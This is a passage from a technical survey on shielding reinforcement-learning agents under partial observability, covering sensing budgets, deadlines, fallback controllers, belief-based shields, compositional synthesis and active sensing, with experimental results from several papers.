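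The grid robot's loop between the starting cell and the cell to its east shows why. Both moves are free, and a budget of 1 is still enough to guarantee reaching the target from either cell, so a shield with that budget always allows them. The robot can therefore repeat them forever and never reach the target. The controller avoids such loops by following the order in which the algorithm settled the beliefs, but the shield's rule compares only costs.

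This problem disappears if every mode has a positive cost. Let *c* be the lowest cost of any mode. Each step uses at least *c* of the remaining budget, which can't fall below zero, so the agent reaches the goal within *R*/*c* steps. With a budget of 10 and a lowest cost of 0.5, for example, it arrives within 20 steps. It is also enough for every loop of allowed moves to contain at least one reading with a positive cost, because the agent can then make only a limited number of zero-cost moves in a row before it has to use some of the budget. A designer can ensure this by adding a small cost to every step, which also makes sense when movement uses energy. However, the added cost changes which strategies have the lowest total cost, and the budget has to cover it.

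In general, no single list of allowed actions permits all successful strategies and no others. Zhu and De Giacomo (2022) prove this in *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Strategies for LTLf Specifications* with an agent that only has to press a button at some point. If a list allows waiting at every step, an agent can obey it and never press. If the list forbids waiting at some step, it rules out an agent that would complete the task by waiting there and pressing one step later. Such a list does exist for safety requirements, a result they credit to Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002). A deadline turns the task into a safety requirement, and a budget is already one, so the shield with both limits can be maximally permissive.

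Zhu and De Giacomo's own solution uses two lists. The "deferring" list allows every action after which the agent can still guarantee reaching the goal, and the "non-deferring" list allows only actions that bring the goal closer. The agent may follow the deferring list for any length of time, but it must eventually switch to the non-deferring list. They prove that this captures every successful strategy. On 391 benchmark problems, computing both lists took only slightly longer than computing a single strategy. The method assumes that the agent sees everything the environment does, so it would need the belief graph to handle hidden state.

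A shield can't check an obligation to switch "eventually" after any finite number of steps, however, so it needs a deadline to enforce one. Let *d*(*b*) be the smallest number of steps that guarantees the goal from *b*, and suppose the budget is ample. While *j* is greater than *d*(*b*), the agent may have time for moves that bring it no closer to the goal. Once *j* equals *d*(*b*), the rule allows only moves after which the goal is guaranteed within *d*(*b*) − 1 steps, so the shield forces the agent to switch while the goal can still be guaranteed by the deadline.

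A shield could also require progress at every step. *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) extracts strategies of this kind and notes that they are not maximally permissive, because they exclude strategies that wait for a bounded number of steps before making progress.

### Keeping the controller as a fallback

An older approach, the Simplex architecture, keeps a verified controller in reserve and needs no list of allowed actions. The learned agent acts until its next action could put the system in a state where the verified controller might fail, and then the verified controller takes over. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally meant for testing new controllers safely on critical systems.

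*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. The method computes a "recoverable region", a set of states from which the verified controller is guaranteed to meet the requirement. In each control cycle, the switching logic predicts all states that the learned controller's command could lead to. If they are all in the region, it passes the command on; otherwise it uses the verified controller's command.

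This region can be much smaller than it needs to be, and their method enlarges it at run time. In a small example, a number *x* must stay between −3 and 8, while the learned controller tries to keep *x* as high as possible. The initial analysis covers only values from −1 to 2. When the learned controller first tries to move *x* to 4, a new analysis shows that the verified controller could recover from there, so the region grows to include 4. From 6, the verified controller would let *x* rise past the limit, so the method searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region. Sending "down" twice is enough. The method adds this patch to the verified controller, and after one more repair the region extends to 8.

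The budget-and-deadline shield can also be seen as a fallback scheme, with the optimal table as its reserve controller. After any allowed pair, the table can take over and finish within both limits. A single reserve controller usually allows fewer pairs. In the seven-state example, suppose the reserve controller looks only at shapes, the deadline is 3 and the budget is 2. If the agent proposes to look at the colour too, the next belief may be {*s*₂}, which this controller never reaches by itself. If the controller stores actions only for beliefs it can reach, it has no action for {*s*₂}, so the switching logic must refuse the proposal even though it is harmless.

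The fallback has the advantage of needing only one verified controller rather than the value of every belief. It also treats the learned controller as a black box. But it doesn't by itself ensure progress, because an agent can stay in the recoverable region forever, as it can in a winning region. Maderbacher and colleagues deal with this by supporting only goals with time limits, such as "reach φ within *t*" or "whenever ψ happens, reach φ within *t*". They add a monitor to the model, whose clock has the same role as the step counter *j*. Both of their controllers read the system's state, so handling hidden state would also require tracking beliefs.

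### Raising the pressure instead of setting a deadline

*Follow the STARs*, by Anand, Nayak and colleagues, avoids a fixed deadline by making progress more and more likely. The shield works on policies that give each action a probability, and it changes those probabilities during the run. Their method starts from a "strategy template", which places three kinds of restriction on an agent's actions:

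- The agent must never take an unsafe action.
- It may take a "co-live" action only finitely often.
- If it keeps returning to the states of a "live group", it must keep taking one of the group's actions.

The shield uses the live groups to push the agent to make progress. For each group, it counts how many times the agent has visited the group's states since last taking one of the group's actions. It multiplies this count by an enforcement parameter γ and adds the result to the weight of each of the group's actions. Then it rescales the weights so that they sum to 1, removes every action whose weight is at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again. Co-live actions lose weight each time the agent takes them, and unsafe actions get weight zero.

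Suppose a state has one live action, which the policy chooses with probability 0.2, and one other action, which it chooses with probability 0.8. If θ = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the two actions become equally likely after six visits in which the agent doesn't take the live action. After 70 such visits, the other action's probability has fallen to 0.1, and the shield removes it. With γ = 1, the shield removes it after seven. The threshold matters for a sure guarantee because, without it, the live action would keep becoming more likely but the agent could, in principle, avoid it forever.

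The number of steps before the agent makes progress thus depends on γ, θ, the policy and how often the agent visits the relevant states, but an operator can adjust γ during the run. For example, a robot can mostly follow its own policy while its battery is full, and go more urgently to the charging station when the battery is low. The shield can also take on new requirements during a run, as long as the robot is in a state from which it can meet all of them.

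*Follow the STARs* tests this on 383 random grids between 5 × 5 and 13 × 13 cells. The robot's policy maximised its average reward, and the shield had to make the robot keep returning to a target region. The baseline was a simple method that perturbs the policy at random, so the robot occasionally reaches the target by chance. Over 100,000 steps per grid, the paper reports many more visits to the target with the shield than with the baseline, for a similar average reward. Raising γ increased the visits further but reduced the reward, especially where the target lay far from the rewarding cells. The tools behind the two closest earlier shields were unavailable for testing, so the comparison doesn't show whether the method outperforms those shields.

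Another experiment used a simulated lunar lander whose policy landed safely but not always on the pad. The shield added the requirement to land on the pad, which a safety shield could not enforce.

All of this assumes that the shield can observe the current state, because the template's restrictions and the visit counts refer to states. The positions in a belief graph are visible, so one could in principle compute a template on the graph. That would extend the method to hidden state, but the template would still have no sensing budget.

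### Which action to substitute, and what interference costs

Whenever an override rejects a proposal, it has to choose the replacement itself. Brorholt and colleagues compared four ways of choosing in a simulation where a car follows another as closely as possible without crashing. All replacements were safe, so only the cost of the ride and the number of interventions differed:

| How the override chooses | Cost | Interventions |
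|---|---|---|
| At random among safe actions | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| To minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| To minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| By the agent's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |

The best choice of replacement reduced the cost by only about 5% and required 29% more interventions. An agent trained with the shield had a cost of 6,912, which was 39% lower than with the random override. Training the agent to work within the shield's limits therefore mattered much more than how the override chose actions.

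The budget-and-deadline shield can replace the agent's proposal with the pair stored in the table, which keeps the worst-case total cost as low as possible. But a proposal combines a move with a choice of sensors, and the shield can often interfere less by changing only one of them. In the seven-state example, if the agent proposes to take its first step with the sensors off, the shield can keep the step and switch on the shape sensor.

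Some shields penalise interference itself. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) attach one to a traffic-light controller. The shield incurs a penalty for imbalance between the queues in the two directions, and a fixed penalty whenever it changes the controller's command. It minimises a weighted sum of the two in the long run, so it allows a poor command if the penalty for changing it would outweigh the improvement in balance.

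They simulated a crossing at which the traffic suddenly shifted until one road carried 65% of arriving cars. The original controller gave each direction a fixed 20 seconds, and long queues built up. Shields with charges of 5, 7 and 9 all cut the total waiting time by orders of magnitude. The shields' model initially represented at most three waiting cars per road. Shields with higher charges intervened less at first, then more once the model had grown to represent the real queues. In the end all three shields intervened equally often and performed equally well.

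A shield of this kind can let a problem happen if the penalty for preventing it is too high. This is reasonable for traffic queues but would be wrong for a requirement that must always hold. A shield with a hard guarantee can use such penalties only to choose among the pairs that its rule already allows.

### After the goal, nothing is protected

Once the run has a good prefix, the shield no longer enforces anything. It would let the grid robot walk from the target straight into a danger cell, because every belief after an accepting one is also accepting and has value 0. The robot can lose protection even before its arrival is certain, because the shield ignores what happens to candidates that have already finished.

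If the robot should also stay out of danger after reaching its target, the designer has to add that requirement before computing the table. Running a separate safety shield is not enough. Suppose the robot would slide into danger from the nearest target, and a safe target is farther away. The goal shield would let the agent delay until only the nearer target is within reach. The safety shield would then block that target, leaving the agent with no allowed move.

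A combined shield avoids this with three changes to the construction:

1. Start with all beliefs in which no candidate is in danger. Repeatedly delete any belief from which no pair (*a*, *m*) keeps every possible next belief in the set. Call what remains *S*.
2. Count only accepting beliefs in *S* as the goal.
3. Give the value ∞ to every belief in which some candidate is in danger, and compute the rest of the table as before.

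Until the belief reaches this new goal, the shield applies the same rule with the new table, and the three proofs still hold. After that, the shield allows any pair that is sure to keep the belief in *S*. By construction, every belief in *S* has at least one such pair.

The extra computation is modest compared with building the belief graph. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015) proves that, for simple safety formulas such as **G** ¬danger, the time to compute a maximally permissive strategy grows linearly with the number of transitions in the game. The states in its games are visible, as they are in the belief graph.

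Staying safe after reaching the goal may require more sensor readings, and no finite budget can cover endless readings. If the budget must also cover this phase, the designer can compute *S* using only the free modes. The robot must then end its mission somewhere it can remain safe with its sensors off.

On the grid, this takes no extra readings, because the robot can move back and forth forever between the target and the cell it came from, which it knows to be safe. In the seven-state example, by contrast, the only action in the goal state *s*₆ leads to the dead end *s*₇. If *s*₇ is merely useless, a budget of 1 guarantees success within three steps, but if it is dangerous, *S* is empty and the shield can't start, whatever the deadline or budget.

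## Shields under partial observation: computation and experiments

The shield with a deadline and a budget needs a value for every belief the agent may reach, so it is practical only if a computer can handle all those beliefs. Experiments with a simpler shield suggest what is feasible. In 2022, Carr and colleagues combined a shield that works on beliefs with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the agent's policy. Their shield has no deadline or sensing budget, and it guarantees only that the agent reaches the goal almost surely.

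### Allowing actions without knowing probabilities

In their study, the agent must never enter a bad state and must reach a goal state with probability 1. Any co-safe formula can be expressed as a requirement of this form on the product of the model and the formula's automaton. The goal states are the product states in which the automaton accepts, and the bad states are those from which it can no longer accept.

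A belief is winning if some policy meets the requirement from it. A shield may allow an action only if every possible next belief is also winning, but it may also forbid actions that meet this condition.

Whether a belief is winning depends only on which states it contains and which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. This is easy to see for the bad states, because the agent has probability 0 of entering one exactly when no possible sequence of outcomes leads there.

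The exact transition probabilities also don't affect whether the agent reaches the goal with probability 1. Suppose the agent follows a fixed rule that chooses actions from the current belief. Because the model is finite, the agent will with probability 1 enter a group of situations that it can't leave and keeps revisiting forever. It reaches the goal with probability 1 if every such group contains a goal state, and these groups depend only on which transitions are possible.

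### Arrival depends on how the agent behaves

An agent that obeys this shield never enters a bad state or a dead end, but it is guaranteed to reach the goal only if it keeps trying every allowed action. Carr and colleagues call such an agent "fair". An agent that always gives each allowed action some fixed positive probability is fair.

The theorem comes from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020). A simple case shows why it holds. From every winning belief, some sequence of allowed actions and possible outcomes leads to the goal. Suppose that there is always such a sequence of at most *n* steps, that the agent picks each allowed action with probability at least ε, and that each possible outcome has probability at least *p*. Then, from any winning belief, the agent reaches the goal within *n* steps with probability at least (ε*p*)ⁿ. The probability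 that it fails to do so in *m* consecutive blocks of *n* steps is at most (1 − (ε*p*)ⁿ)ᵐ, which tends to 0 as *m* grows.

The same calculation shows that the guarantee is weak. If the agent picks at random among four actions, each with a single outcome, and the goal is ten steps away, the lower bound on its chance of success in ten steps is (1/4)¹⁰, or less than one in a million. Most agents will do far better, but the theorem sets no upper limit on the number of steps. Carr and colleagues note that shields with a finite horizon or a bound on cost, such as the deadline shield, do provide a limit, but they did not use such shields in their experiments.

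Fairness is also a safer assumption during training than afterwards. Most learning algorithms explore at random, but a trained agent may always take the action it rates highest. Such an agent is not fair unless the shield leaves it only one action, and it can loop forever without violating the shield.

### Six grid worlds

Carr and colleagues tested the shield in six domains from Junges and colleagues, all of them small grids with some hidden information:

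| Domain | Task | States | Possible beliefs | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Cross a maze of traps, with an uncertain start and uncertain step length | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 2 s |
| Refuel | Cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6 s |
| Rocks | Deliver a valuable rock and never pick up a dangerous one | 331 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 19 s |
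| Evade | Reach a door without being caught by a faster robot | 4,232 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 142 s |
| Intercept | Meet a robot before it leaves by one of two exits | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 116 s |
| Avoid | Reach the opposite corner while keeping away from patrolling robots | 5,976 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 167 s |

The experiments trained agents with five algorithms: DQN, DDQN, PPO, discrete SAC and REINFORCE. The shield acted as a mask. Most of the reported results are for REINFORCE, which updates its policy after complete episodes. An episode is one attempt at the task, limited to 100 steps (350 in Evade). Each REINFORCE agent trained for 5,000 episodes.

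| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

According to the original caption, these figures are violations per episode, but an agent can have at most one violation per episode. They must therefore be the number of episodes out of 5,000 that had a violation, averaged over the six domains. On this reading, the agent without a shield violated the requirement in 63% of episodes during training and 20% afterwards.

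The zeros only confirm the theorem, because the shield used an accurate model of the simulated world. In the other two rows, the agent trained with the shield for the first 1,000 episodes. When the shield was then switched off suddenly, the agent committed 1,867 violations in the remaining 4,000 episodes, because it had never learned to avoid some of the unsafe actions itself. In the gradual version, the probability of the shield applying at each step fell from 1 towards 0, so the agent received occasional penalties while it still had some protection.

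There were only 27 violations during the phase-out partly because the shield was still active some of the time. The comparison after training, 5 against 502, is more informative if the probability of using the shield had reached 0 by then. Carr and colleagues suggest phasing out a shield when it is overly cautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not critical. The agent keeps most of its safe behavior, but its safety is no longer guaranteed.

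### Is knowing the belief enough?

A shield has to track the belief anyway, and the agent can also use it as an extra input. Carr and colleagues tested this without a shield. The extra input made learning faster, but it was less effective than a shield and did not prevent violations.

In one unshielded run in the Obstacle maze, the agent knew which cells it might be in and estimated future reward at about 733 for west, 784 for south, 606 for north and 687 for east. South was an excellent move from some of those cells but risked a collision from others. The agent went south twice and hit an obstacle, for a penalty of 1,000. A shield would have blocked the move because it was unsafe from some of the cells, regardless of its average reward.

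Carr and colleagues then gave an unshielded agent the raw observation, the belief and the list of actions the shield would have allowed. A shielded agent that saw only the raw observation still did far better in the same maze. The shield also gave its agent more useful experience to learn from. An unshielded agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, while one choosing at random among the shield's allowed actions reached the goal after about 47. The only positive reward came at the goal, so the unshielded agent seldom received any.

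The main difficulty was the hidden state. When Carr and colleagues made the domains fully visible, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six, even without a shield. Giving extra reward for progress towards the goal made early learning faster but could reduce the final performance, and it seemed to encourage agents without a shield to take risks.

### Where the shield helped little

In Evade, an agent that chose at random reached the door in about 1% of episodes without a shield and in only 8% with one. The shield seldom restricted the agent, and when it did, an equally good action was often available. In one run, it blocked a move south at step 9, and the agent went east. At step 25 it blocked both south and east, and the agent scanned the whole grid instead of moving, which narrowed down where the other robot might be. The shield mostly prevented collisions that were very unlikely,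 so an agent without a shield rarely collided with the other robot, and its average reward was similar.

The choice of learning algorithm still mattered as well. In Intercept, DQN and DDQN struggled to find the best policy even with the shield.

In Refuel, the shield can make performance worse. The rover's moves have uncertain results, and it needs some luck to cross the grid before its energy runs out. The shield makes the rover go back and recharge before it strays too far from a charging station, so it may need several attempts. When Carr and colleagues cut the episodes to fewer than 13 steps, the shielded agent never arrived, while the unshielded agent often did by risking an empty battery. The shield's disadvantage faded as episodes became longer.

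This is the practical difference between an almost-sure and a sure guarantee. If every crossing depends on chance, the worst-case cost-to-go is infinite for any number of remaining steps, so the deadline shield cannot start. The almost-sure shield can start, but it can't guarantee when the rover will arrive.

### How the number of beliefs grows

With |*S*| model states and |*Q*| automaton states, there are at most 2^(|*S*| · |*Q*|) beliefs, one for each set of product states. The number is smaller if the agent always receives the same kind of report, because a belief can then contain only states that produce the same report. In that case, the total depends mostly on the size of the largest group of such states.

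The Obstacle maze is an extreme case because the agent can tell only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or on an ordinary cell. The 6 × 6 version has 37 states and 1.1 × 10⁹ beliefs, which is about 2³⁰, the number that 30 indistinguishable states would produce. The 8 × 8 version has 65 states and 2.9 × 10¹⁷ beliefs (about 2⁵⁸), so 28 more states multiplied the number of beliefs by more than 200 million. Evade has over a hundred times as many states as the smaller maze but only a tenth as many beliefs, because its agent observes more.

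An agent that can turn off its sensors loses this advantage. With the sensors off, all states look alike, and in principle any set of states may be a belief. The grid robot avoided this problem only because it always knew its own position.

### Building a winning region from simple policies

Junges and colleagues found a way to compute shields for such models without listing the beliefs. They use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints. Modern solvers can often handle thousands of constraints, even though the general problem is hard.

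The solver first looks for a very simple policy, one that chooses actions from the latest observation alone and remembers nothing. The constraints require the policy to have at least one action for each observation and never to lead to a bad state. They also give each state that the policy may reach a number, its rank. Unless the state is a goal, the policy must have some action with a possible outcome of lower rank. Following these outcomes always leads to the goal, so a path to the goal exists from every reachable state. (This gives an almost-sure guarantee. If every outcome had to have a lower rank, the guarantee would be sure.)

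Policies without memory are often not enough. In one example, a maze has a corridor with three passages leading south, one at each end and one in the middle. The goal is at the bottom of the middle passage, and each outer passage has a trap at the bottom. The cells halfway down the three passages look the same. An agent that starts halfway down an outer passage has to go north there and later go south from the identical-looking cell in the middle passage, which no policy without memory can do.

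The method solves this in two rounds. In the first, the solver finds a policy that works from the two ends of the corridor. The method then adds a "shortcut" that lets later policies switch to this one wherever it is sure to work. In the second round, the solver finds the policy "go north, then take the shortcut", which covers the outer passages. The method continues until the solver finds no new winning beliefs. Each round can therefore build on simple policies, although the combined behaviour may need a lot of memory.

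The method saves space by storing only the largest winning beliefs. This is enough because every subset of a winning belief is also winning. An agent with a smaller belief knows more, and it can ignore the extra information. The worst-case cost-to-go also can't increase when the belief shrinks, so a deadline shield could store its table in a similar way.

The region is valid after every round, so a shield can use it even if the computation stops early. But the method may miss some winning beliefs, in which case the shield forbids more than it needs to. Junges and colleagues can remove this limitation by adding memory to the model, but this makes the computation much larger.

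The experiments compared the new method with a standard tool that computes the complete winning region, with a limit of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory per run. The new method finished on all twelve test models, and the standard tool finished on three. The model with the most beliefs was a version of Rocks with 816 states and 7.7 × 10²⁵ beliefs, on which the new method took 753 seconds and 13,650 calls to the solver. On the smaller version of Rocks, the new method took 19 seconds and the standard tool took 400.

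Junges and colleagues report that their method found the complete winning region in practice, but the standard tool could have confirmed this on only three models, so the evidence for the larger ones is limited.

Stopping as soon as the region covers the start is faster but gives a less permissive shield. In the larger version of Avoid, it reduced the time from 745 seconds to 40, but the region contained about 7 × 10¹⁰ beliefs instead of 2.9 × 10¹⁷. The smaller region is enough for a single controller, but it would give a learning agent much less freedom to explore.

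### Splitting the model into parts

The 2022 experiments used shields from this method, but larger grids soon exceeded its limits. In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu divide the model into parts and compute a shield for each. Obstacle and Refuel have four parts, one for each quarter of the grid. Evade and Intercept have 16, one for each combination of the agent's quarter and the other robot's quarter.

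Each part also includes the states just beyond its border, so its shield can check whether leaving the part is safe. At run time, each shield receives only the candidates that lie in its part. The agent may take an action only if all shields allow it.

A few of the results show the gain. The timeout was 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours:

| Model | States in the whole model | Time for a single shield | States per part | Time for all parts |
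|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | Timed out | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | Timed out | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Intercept, 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

Where both methods finished, the new one was up to 11 times faster, except on the smallest maze, where it was slightly slower. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu describe the improvement as two orders of magnitude in the size of the environment, but the state counts they list don't support this. Among models of known size, the largest they solved in parts has 49,235 states, less than five times the 10,368 of the largest they solved whole. They also solved a 16 × 16 version of Evade in parts, but don't give the size of the whole model. The gain may be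 much greater when measured in beliefs, because a few dozen extra states that look alike can multiply the number of beliefs by many millions.

The paper proves that the combined shield keeps the safety guarantee, since no sequence of actions allowed by all the shields can lead to a bad state. It has no corresponding theorem for reaching the goal. In parts that do not contain the goal, the target is instead a border with a part closer to it, and the evidence that this works is experimental. Agents with the combined shield succeeded in 75% of runs during training and 95% afterwards, compared with 90% and 95% with a single shield, and 25% and 40% without a shield.

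Neither shielded setting had any violations. The unshielded agents had 3,153 violations during training and 1,023 afterwards, exactly as in 2022, although the new study has four domains instead of six. These figures may therefore come from the earlier study rather than from new runs.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will always have an allowed action. Suppose two candidates are on opposite sides of a border, and the only safe move is north for one and south for the other. Each part's shield covers one candidate and allows only the move that is safe for it, so no move is allowed by both shields. A single shield for the whole model would have kept the agent from reaching such a belief, because it is computed for the candidates together.

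### Building beliefs only when the search needs them

Another way to reduce computation is to start from the formula and create beliefs as the search reaches them. Researchers have developed this approach for LTLf, a version of linear temporal logic for runs that end, where "always" means "until the end of the run". The controller decides when to stop, but it must do so after finitely many steps and when the formula holds whatever the hidden inputs have been. This is a sure guarantee of finishing, much like the one for co-safe formulas, and it also doesn't cover what happens afterwards.

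Tabajara and Vardi's *LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2020) tested three methods for this problem, apparently the first implementations of temporal synthesis with hidden inputs. One method was exponentially worse than another in theory but often faster in practice, because its representation was more compact. All three built the complete automaton of beliefs before looking for a controller.

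*On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) combines these two stages. After each step, the method computes the formula that the rest of the run must satisfy. If a hidden input could have had several values, the method computes a formula for each value and joins them with "and". The combined formula serves as the belief, and the search for a winning strategy can stop before the method has created all the beliefs.

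One of their examples has a hidden input *u*, a visible input *i* and an output *o* that the controller sets after seeing *i*. If *u* is true at the last step, *o* must have equalled *i* at some point. If *u* is false at the last step, *i* or *o* must have been true at some point. A controller that could see *u* would finish in one step, but one that can't see it has to satisfy both conditions. When *i* is true, setting *o* to true satisfies both at once. When *i* is false, the controller can set *o* to true to satisfy the second condition, then copy *i* at the next step to satisfy the first. Not seeing *u* therefore adds one step in the worst case.

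Storing beliefs as formulas also reduces their number, because different sets of remaining requirements can amount to the same formula. The worst case is doubly exponential in the number of subformulas, compared with triply exponential for the earlier belief-based method.

Alon and colleagues compared their tool with the faster of two older tools on each family of problems, with a limit of 90 seconds per problem. On three families designed for hidden inputs, their tool was 28 to 127 times faster. On four families of games from a synthesis competition, with a random half of the environment's variables hidden, it was 4.8 to 7,893 times faster. Stopping the search early accounted for a factor of 1.2 to 17, depending on the family, so most of the improvement came from the new way of constructing beliefs.

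The method keeps the full guarantee, but it produces one controller rather than a set of allowed actions. A shield would benefit less from the early stop, because it would let the agent reach beliefs that the controller would never visit. The hidden inputs are also fixed in advance, so the controller can't choose to observe one of them.

### Choosing sensors while acting

Two other methods do let the system choose what to observe. In *Integrating active sensing into reactive synthesis with temporal logic constraints*, Fu and Topcu (2014) first solve the problem as if every state were visible, which gives a winning move for each state without computing with beliefs in advance. At run time, the system tracks its belief and collects the winning moves for all the states in it. If each of these moves, taken from any state in the belief, leads to a state that would be winning with full information,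 the system picks one of the moves at random. Otherwise it uses its sensors to shrink the belief until this condition holds.

The random choice ensures progress. Whichever candidate is the true state, the system has a positive chance of picking the right move for it. With probability 1, a long enough run of right moves eventually occurs, so the guarantee is almost-sure. It holds only if the sensors can always resolve a belief for which the rule gives no move. Otherwise, the system can get stuck. For example, it might take a short route through a junction where its sensors don't work, even though a longer route would have been safe without sensing. The plan assumes full information, so it gives the system no reason to prefer the longer route.

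Fu and Topcu tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid, where a robot had to visit three regions in turn, repeatedly, without running into a moving monster. The robot couldn't see the monster but could test a chosen cell for its smell. Without such tests, no strategy could complete the task with probability 1. Building the game took about 40 seconds, solving it took at most 14, and each run-time decision took less than a millisecond. At times the robot's belief contained 43 candidates, because it made no tests while the monster posed no immediate danger.

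Each sensing phase uses as few sensing actions as possible in the worst case, but the method doesn't minimise the total cost. In the seven-state example, the system arrives in *s*₂, *s*₃ or *s*₄ and can finish safely after seeing only the shape, at a cost of 1. Under Fu and Topcu's rule, it would have to see the colour as well, at a cost of 2. With full information, the fastest move is *b* in *s*₂ and *a* in *s*₃. If the system sees a rectangle, it may be in either state, and *b* is fatal in *s*₃, so the rule gives no move even though *a* is safe in both states.

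Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Logic Task Planning for Autonomous Systems With Active Acquisition of Information*, do the heavy computation before the system starts. They build a graph of how the belief changes with each sensing decision and each move, and compute its winning regions. At run time, the system only has to look up a sensing decision and a move that keep it on course to meet its requirement. Their model is non-deterministic, and the guarantee is sure, meaning that the controller must meet the requirement on every possible run.

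Li and colleagues prove that any controller their method produces is correct (soundness) and that the method finds one whenever one exists (completeness). The system therefore never gets stuck, which they identify as a risk in an earlier method that avoids building all the beliefs. The computation can grow exponentially with the number of states, although they report much better performance in their experiments. They also ran the method on a real ground vehicle.

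The model can limit which sensors the vehicle uses at the same time. If the vehicle has power for only two of its three sensors, the designer leaves out the option of using all three. This limit applies to each step separately, so the vehicle may still use two sensors at every step for as long as it runs. Limiting total sensing requires a running count of the sensing already used.

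## What a limit on sensing does to the guarantee

The budget-and-deadline shield keeps such a count, the remaining budget *r*. The smallest budget with which it can start is *V*ₖ of the initial belief, where *k* is the deadline. This value is infinite if the deadline is too short, and it falls in stages to the worst-case cost without a deadline as *k* increases. A budget below that cost is too small however long the agent has. For the grid robot, the value drops to 2 at a deadline of nine steps and to 1 at thirteen.

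In *The Sensing Cost of Monitoring and Synthesis*, Almagor, Kuperberg and Kupferman describe the same tension for controllers that run forever. A controller can often use its sensors less by delaying a reading, but it may then take longer to reach its goals. They leave this trade-off to future work. For a co-safe mission with a finite model, the table of *V*ⱼ gives the exact trade-off between time and sensing.

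### What early spending costs

An agent can obey the shield at every step and still eliminate most of its later choices. Suppose a delivery robot starts in a hall, one step from a junction with two exits, only one of which is open. At the junction, the robot can use a camera, which costs 2, and get out within two steps. It can instead use a touch sensor, which costs 1, but getting out then takes four steps because the robot has to drive up to an exit to use the sensor. In each step before that, the robot can move on or stay, and either way it can also take a reading that costs 1 and helps with its other work but reveals nothing about the exits.

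The least budgets that guarantee leaving the building are:

| Steps left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the hall | ∞ | ∞ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| At the junction | ∞ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With a deadline of 6 and a budget of 3, the shield lets the robot stay in the hall for a step and take an extra reading. That leaves five steps and 2 units. The shield stops the robot from doing this again, since leaving from the hall in four steps takes 2 units and the robot would have only 1. It allows a second extra reading on the way to the junction. The robot then arrives with four steps and 1 unit, and has to start using the touch sensor at once. Without the extra readings, it would have arrived with four steps and 3 units. It could then have used either sensor, or waited two steps and used the camera.

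The quantity that shrinks here is the slack, *r* − *V*ⱼ(*b*), which is the budget beyond what the guarantee needs. Each pair (*a*, *m*) has an excess cost compared with the best pair in the table:

*e* = *g*(*m*) + max over successors *b*′ of *V*ⱼ₋₁(*b*′) − *V*ⱼ(*b*).

The excess is never negative, because *V*ⱼ(*b*) is the smallest value the first two terms can have. The shield allows a pair exactly when its excess is at most the slack. The slack then falls by *e* in the worst case, but a lucky report can raise it. The robot begins with a slack of 2, and each extra reading uses up 1. When the slack is 0, the shield allows only the pairs that are optimal in the table.

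Waiting can use up slack even with the sensors off. If the robot stays in the hall when it has five steps left, the budget it needs rises from 1 to 2, because the touch sensor is now too slow.

A learning agent therefore needs *j* and *r* among its inputs, or at least the slack. Otherwise the shield will sometimes allow many actions and sometimes only a few in situations that look the same to the agent. The agent also can't learn to save a reading for later if it doesn't know how much it has left.

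### A budget that refills

A robot with a battery can recharge, so the limit applies to the energy it uses between charges. *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2023) builds a shield for this case. In its model, each action uses a whole number of units of energy, and certain states fully recharge the battery. The agent must never run out of energy and must reach a goal with probability 1. Subject to these requirements, it tries to minimise its expected cost, which is counted separately from energy.

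The shield is a table with one threshold for each belief and action, and it allows an action if the battery level is at least the threshold. The budget-and-deadline shield can take the same form, with a separate set of thresholds for each number of steps left. Charging stations lower the thresholds. At a station, the threshold for an action is 0 if a full battery is enough for whatever follows. The size of the table does not depend on the battery's capacity, whereas building the battery level into the states would multiply the number of states by the capacity.

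Finding the thresholds is difficult. To reach the goal with probability 1, the agent needs a policy that works from every candidate state in its belief, since any of them may be the true one. A standard construction checks this by marking one candidate in each belief as the true state. Ajdarów and colleagues show that the known algorithm for visible states gives wrong answers on these marked beliefs. In their counterexample, the agent is in one of two states that look alike. One requires action *a* and the other action *b*, and the wrong choice leads to a charging station from which the goal is unreachable. No policy can therefore reach the goal with probability 1. The algorithm still reports that one does, because it treats the mark as visible and lets the policy choose the action that suits the marked state.

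The dead end escapes notice because an agent stuck at a charging station never runs out of energy. The corrected method removes this escape in three steps:

1. For each marked belief, compute the least charge with which the agent can avoid running out and has some chance of reaching the goal.
2. If no charge is enough for one of the candidates at a charging station, delete the station from that belief, whichever candidate has the mark.
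3. Repeat until there is nothing left to delete.

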